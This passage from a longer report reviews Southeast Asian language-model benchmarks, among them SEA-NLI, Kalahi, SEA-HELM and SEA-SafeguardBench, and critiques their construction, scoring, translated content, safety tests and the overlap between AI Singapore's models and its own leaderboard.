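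A filter like this removes easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, since a good program's answers won't match them. Human checking is therefore essential. Twenty-seven native speakers reviewed the final set, which led the team to change 8.89% of the labels. Eight people reviewed the Thai items, but only one reviewed the 331 Filipino items, so the team could not compare reviewers' judgments on those.

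Chomphooyod and colleagues tested 17 models. In the Southeast Asian languages, the average score fell from 81.9 out of 100 on the normal items to 70.3 on the hard ones. A 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION model scored highest on the hard items at 81.9, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 81.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 78.7.

The parallel versions help identify why a model makes mistakes. If it answers an item correctly only in English, it probably has trouble with the other language, as Llama 3.1 8B did on 30.6% of items. If it is wrong in both, the team attributes the error to missing cultural knowledge, which it considers the main cause of errors.

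One of its own experiments casts doubt on that explanation. The team gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a summary of the relevant cultural topic along with each item. In the Southeast Asian languages, the model's score rose by 2.8 points on the normal items but only 0.7 on the hard ones. If missing knowledge were the main problem, supplying it would probably have helped more. Some of the hard items may have debatable answers. In one Thai example, the team treats wearing a scout uniform to an ordination ceremony as a contradiction because it would be highly unusual. It could still happen, though, so "neither" seems at least as good an answer.

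The hard items also contain a clue unrelated to culture, the length of the second sentence. A rule based on that length alone scores 54.0 on them in English, higher than all three of the smaller, older-style models in the study. The team attributes this result to the large share of items in which the second sentence follows from the first. Two larger models did worse than chance when given only the second sentence, so they were evidently not relying on such clues alone.

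### What model drafting gains and loses

SEA-NLI has over 14 times as many items as Kalahi and covers eight countries instead of one. Repeating Kalahi's process in eight countries would take eight sets of writers, focus groups and validators. For Khmer and Burmese, which have few tests of any kind, using a drafted and checked test may be much better than waiting for a handwritten one.

By Kalahi's standard, though, SEA-NLI is mostly top-down. Its topics come from Wikipedia, and native speakers could reject a topic or correct a sentence, but they weren't first asked what mattered in their lives. This process could produce a question about *mano* if Wikipedia covers the custom. It would be much harder to learn from an encyclopedia that the right thing to do depends on a person's income or how close they are to the people around them, as the focus groups pointed out.

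Using a model to write a test also risks favouring its successors. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a GPT model partly because models tend to favour their own output. GPT-5.4 could have a small advantage, though its result on the hard items doesn't suggest a large one.

The two tests also differ in how many people shaped their Filipino material. Four people wrote Kalahi's 150 prompts, 17 criticised them and three validated them. SEA-NLI has more than twice as many Filipino items, and their final review depended on one person's judgement.

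## SEA-HELM, its safety tests and the scoring of SEA-LION, 2025 to 2026

SEA-HELM combines LINDSEA, Kalahi and a larger number of existing datasets in one suite and ranks models by their results. AI Singapore released it in early 2025 with tests in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It takes its name and approach from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests models on many abilities together. One of the SEA-HELM paper's ten authors works at Stanford.

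### Five kinds of test

Susanto and colleagues sort SEA-HELM's tests into five "pillars". NLP (natural language processing) Classics contains older tasks like those in BHASA, such as translating, summarising and judging sentiment. LLM-Specifics tests whether a model follows instructions and can hold a conversation. In 2025, SEA Linguistics consisted of LINDSEA, in Indonesian and Tamil, and SEA Culture consisted of Kalahi, in Filipino. The fifth pillar is Safety.

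BHASA used both English and native prompts, but SEA-HELM uses only native ones because the team thinks a model that fully supports a language should understand instructions in it. Each prompt also includes an instruction to put a label before the answer, such as *Jawaban* ("answer") in Indonesian. A program looks for the label and, if it is missing, treats the question as unanswered. This makes marking simple, but a correct answer without the label scores no better than a wrong one.

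The instruction-following test, SEA-IFEval, needed more adaptation. It is based on IFEval, a set of English instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a certain number of bullet points. Thai, Tamil and Burmese have no capital letters, so the team dropped the tasks about capitalisation. The final version has 21 kinds of instruction with five examples each, so each of the 105 answers is worth almost a point. In one Vietnamese example, the model has to repeat the user's request word for word before giving a child-friendly summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. Co-author Jian Gang Ngui noted in the slides *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* (2025) that the test doesn't measure how good the summary is.

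A model may also follow an instruction but reply in English. To penalise this, the team multiplies accuracy by the share of replies in the right language, so a model with 80% accuracy that uses the right language 90% of the time gets 72%. This approximates the share of replies that are right in both respects, which could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the replies in the wrong language also broke the instructions.

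SEA-MTBench tests conversation by giving the model a request and then a follow-up, such as describing a character and then adding a literary allusion to every sentence. In 2025 GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the score was the model's win rate. By January 2026 Susanto and colleagues had switched the judge to GPT-4.1. The Kalahi team had rejected grading by commercial models in 2024 because of their Western bias, and that objection seems to apply here too.

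### How the scores add up

Guessing gets 50% on a task with two options and 25% on one with four, so raw scores aren't comparable. SEA-HELM rescales them with this formula:

normalised score = (raw score − chance score) ÷ (100 − chance score) × 100

A raw score of 75% becomes 50 on a two-choice task and about 67 on a four-choice task.

The team averages the normalised task scores within each "competency", such as reasoning, then averages the competencies within each language, and finally the languages. The nine-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 model based on Google's Gemma 2 scored 65.1 in Indonesian, 64.2 in Vietnamese, 59.9 in Thai, 59.6 in Tamil and 67.2 in Filipino, which gives a regional score of 63.2. Filipino and Tamil have different tests, so the higher Filipino score doesn't show that the model is better at Filipino than at Tamil.

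Equal weighting gives some small datasets a lot of influence. Kalahi's 150 prompts were the only Filipino test of culture, one of seven competencies, so they determined a seventh of the Filipino score. One weak language can also sharply lower a model's overall score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored only 14.7 in Tamil and finished 9.6 points behind a SEA-LION v3 model of similar size based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Without Tamil, the gap would have been 3.7 points. Qwen scored slightly higher in Indonesian, 61.1 to 60.6, which matters more to someone building an app for users in Jakarta.

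OpenAI's GPT-4o came first in the 2025 results with 68.9, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 68.3. The best SEA-LION model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.1. Susanto and colleagues emphasised the gains small models made from further training on Southeast Asian languages, which raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.7 to 55.7 and Gemma 2 9B from 60.0 to 63.2. But the original Gemma scored higher than the retrained Llama, so the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the further training.

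### How much was still translated

The 2025 paper lists which datasets came from native text and which from translation. Counting each task separately in each language, 28 of the 50 tests used translated data.

| Language | Tests in 2025 | Tests using translated data | Pillars without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 10 | 6 | Linguistics |
| Indonesian | 12 | 4 | Culture |
| Tamil | 10 | 6 | Culture, Safety |
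| Thai | 9 | 6 | Linguistics, Culture |
| Vietnamese | 9 | 6 | Linguistics, Culture |

People did all the translation except for the Tamil test of whether one sentence follows from another, for which the team again used a machine-translated set.

Translation tasks need the same text in two languages, but SEA-IFEval and SEA-MTBench, which the team made itself, also began as English tests. In Thai and Vietnamese, only the tests of sentiment, summarising and toxicity used native text, while those of reasoning, following instructions and conversation all came from English. This is consistent with the group's stated position, which allows careful translation. But a high Thai score in 2025 mostly reflected performance on translated Thai, and if translationese distorts scores, as the group suspects, it may have distorted these.

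### Safety in 2025: recognising abuse

Susanto and colleagues began with toxicity detection, in which a model decides whether a text is abusive, to address the concern that models are less safe in the region's languages. They had datasets in Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, all drawn from text originally written in those languages, but none in Tamil. The Filipino texts are tweets about Philippine elections, and the Thai prompt includes an instruction to count sarcasm as toxic.

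The team warned that passing these tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, since no test can cover every unsafe response. The tests also didn't measure how models respond to harmful requests, so a model could label every hateful tweet correctly and still write one when asked. Passing may not even be necessary, since a model could reliably refuse dangerous requests while misjudging sarcasm on Thai Twitter.

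In late 2025, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore built on a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). But AI Singapore warned in its description of the model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, that it "has not been aligned for safety".

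### SEA-SafeguardBench

In 2026 AI Singapore added a much larger safety test, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), to SEA-HELM. Two of its paper's five authors also worked on the SEA-HELM paper, but Susanto is not among the five. The test was designed for safeguards, models that flag harmful prompts or responses so that a company can block them. Chat models can do the same job when instructed to.

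The benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven languages of the region: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They come from three sources:

- The general set contains 600 prompts and responses per language, from three English safety benchmarks. The team put them through Google's translation software, and bilingual annotators edited the results. They could make a prompt ruder if that sounded more realistic.
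- For the "in-the-wild" set, native speakers proposed 1,338 cultural topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, in both English and their own language.
- The content-generation set starts from lists of things people should not do in each country. Templates turn these into English requests, for instance for an article that encourages the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and professional translators translated both.

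Tasawong and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark for the region must be natively authored, but only the in-the-wild prompts fully fit that description. The content-generation set covers local subjects but was written in English, so it is closer to a translated test.

Their main measure reflects how well a model's confidence scores separate harmful texts from safe ones, and a perfect result is 100. These are some of the results for prompts, with English first and the average for the region's languages second:

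| Model | General | Content generation | In the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 / 92.3 | 65.2 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 98.1 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 90.9 / 88.5 | 65.4 / 64.7 | 98.2 / 97.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 / 87.5 | 65.8 / 65.3 | 98.0 / 97.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 56.7 / 47.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 / 72.5 | 40.1 / 33.8 | 86.6 / 75.6 |

Across all the models, switching from English to the region's languages lowered the average score by 5 to 6 points, and moving from the general set to the content-generation set lowered it by about 36 points, even in English. The models had little trouble with local names and festivals when a prompt's intent was clear, but did poorly on local taboos. These results suggest that an English test about Southeast Asian taboos would reveal much of the larger weakness, which a translated English safety test would miss however well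 it was translated.

The 36-point drop probably overstates the difference, though. On this measure, guessing earns a score roughly equal to the share of harmful items. The general set is balanced, but in the content-generation set annotators disagreed about many items, which the team labelled "sensitive" and counted as safe when scoring prompts. This lowered the share of harmful prompts, and so the score expected from guessing. For responses, where sensitive items counted as harmful, the drop was only 21 points.

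Annotators had to consider whether a text was appropriate in their country "in terms of tradition and regulation". According to Tasawong and colleagues, criticising Thailand's royal family is legal but insulting it is not. Annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe. A response labelled "sensitive" for this reason counts as harmful, so a safeguard can raise its score by blocking lawful political speech. A developer might want to know that a text will upset people in Thailand without wanting to suppress it. In an appendix, the team also reports scores that leave out the sensitive items, which helps to separate texts that may upset people from texts that should be blocked.

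In a further experiment, the team told three models to consider the norms of the country in question. On content-generation prompts in the region's languages, SEA-LION's score rose by 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3's fell by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that such an instruction helps only a model that has already learned about the region. This is plausible, but they did not include Gemma 3 27B, the model closest to this version of SEA-LION, in the experiment. Without the instruction, Gemma did slightly better than SEA-LION on the same prompts.

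### The 2026 revision

For the original leaderboard, the team ran each model once, at a setting that makes answers as predictable as possible. They therefore gave no margins of error, and nobody could tell whether GPT-4o's 0.6-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 reflected a real difference. Ngui also pointed out that people don't normally use models at that setting.

In January 2026 Susanto and colleagues switched to eight runs per model, using each developer's default settings. They average the eight results for each question, then resample the questions 2,000 times to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the overall score depends on which questions are in the test. This accounts for random variation, but not for errors such as a wrong answer key or a judge that misreads Burmese.

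The same update added Malay and Burmese, a few tests in Lao and Khmer, and new categories for knowledge and images. The suite now also includes SEA-NLI and a short version of Global MMLU, so Kalahi is no longer its only cultural test.

AI Singapore used the revised suite to evaluate SEA-LION v4.8, which it built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. The scores date from 15 September 2026. For the larger model, with 120 billion parameters, they were as follows:

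| Language | Nemotron 3 Super, overall | SEA-LION v4.8, overall | Nemotron 3 Super, safety | SEA-LION v4.8, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 47.42 | 47.50 |
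| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 | 28.51 | 40.21 |

Overall scores rose in every language, but Tamil and Burmese account for over 60% of the regional gain. Some of the Tamil improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format. The original Nemotron scored close to zero on Tamil reasoning and zero on Tamil safety, possibly because it often left out the answer label. It scored 39.51 for following instructions in Tamil, and SEA-LION scored 77.11. Better formatting would still help users, but it would mean that knowledge of Tamil improved less than the overall score suggests.

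Most of the improvement in safety came from Tamil. Without Tamil, the average safety score rose only from 33.3 to 36.0. Safety scores fell by 3.29 points in Filipino and 5.87 in Indonesian, even though the overall scores in both languages rose. AI Singapore acknowledged that the safety results were mixed, but it published these scores without the new confidence intervals, so it is hard to say whether the fall in Filipino is more than noise.

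The September comparison includes only Nemotron models, so it doesn't show how SEA-LION v4.8 compares with the leading models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The 2025 scores can't show this either, because the languages and the tests have changed.

### When one institute makes the models and the test

AI Singapore chooses the tasks in SEA-HELM, runs the leaderboard and develops models that compete on it. Susanto is credited on both the suite and the models. This overlap can affect the results even if nobody cheats. Developers who know a test well may train for the skills it measures, and an institute may prefer to announce the comparisons in which its model does well.

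Alibaba Cloud also used the rankings for promotion. Its *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) carried the subheading "Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard", which omitted that this was true only among open models below a certain size. TechNode reported that AI Singapore handled the evaluation in its collaboration with Alibaba.

Builders of regional models commonly evaluate their own models. OpenThai, which develops models for Thai, also runs a leaderboard that includes them. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used SEA-HELM scores to choose which models to turn into safeguards, then tested the safeguards on their own benchmark, SEA-SafeguardBench. Their largest safeguard scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on responses, against 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma. They had trained it on synthetic data about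 the region's cultures, so a good result on their own cultural test is less surprising than one on another team's test would be.

AI Singapore has made it fairly easy for outsiders to check its work. The code for SEA-HELM is public under a permissive licence, and its *SEA-LION v4* page links to a public collection of the evaluation datasets, so another group can rerun a model and compare the scores. This would catch mistakes as well as bias. In the tables for SEA-LION v4.8, for example, each of the five models has the same Indonesian score for conversation as for generating text, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

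SEA-HELM is also integrated with Stanford's HELM. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) says that every HELM leaderboard publishes all requests and responses, so readers can read the answers behind a score. But this applies only to results on HELM leaderboards, and AI Singapore runs a separate leaderboard.

Any developer, including AI Singapore, can train on public test data, and a model may then memorise the answers. Tasawong and colleagues give the size of SEA-SafeguardBench "solely for the public set", which suggests that they withheld some items. Unpublished questions protect better against memorisation, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

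GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 beat every SEA-LION model in the 2025 results, which is some evidence against crude favouritism but little evidence about subtler bias. Subtler bias would matter most between close competitors, and a test made by other people is more useful for detecting it. On SEA-HELM's Filipino tests, the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 scored 70.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 66.6. FilBench, a separate Filipino leaderboard, places Qwen2.5-72B, with 63.08, above a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 model. The two leaderboards use different tasks, so this reversal doesn't prove that SEA-HELM favours SEA-LION, but it is a good reason not to treat a four-point lead on SEA-HELM as proof that one model is better at Filipino.
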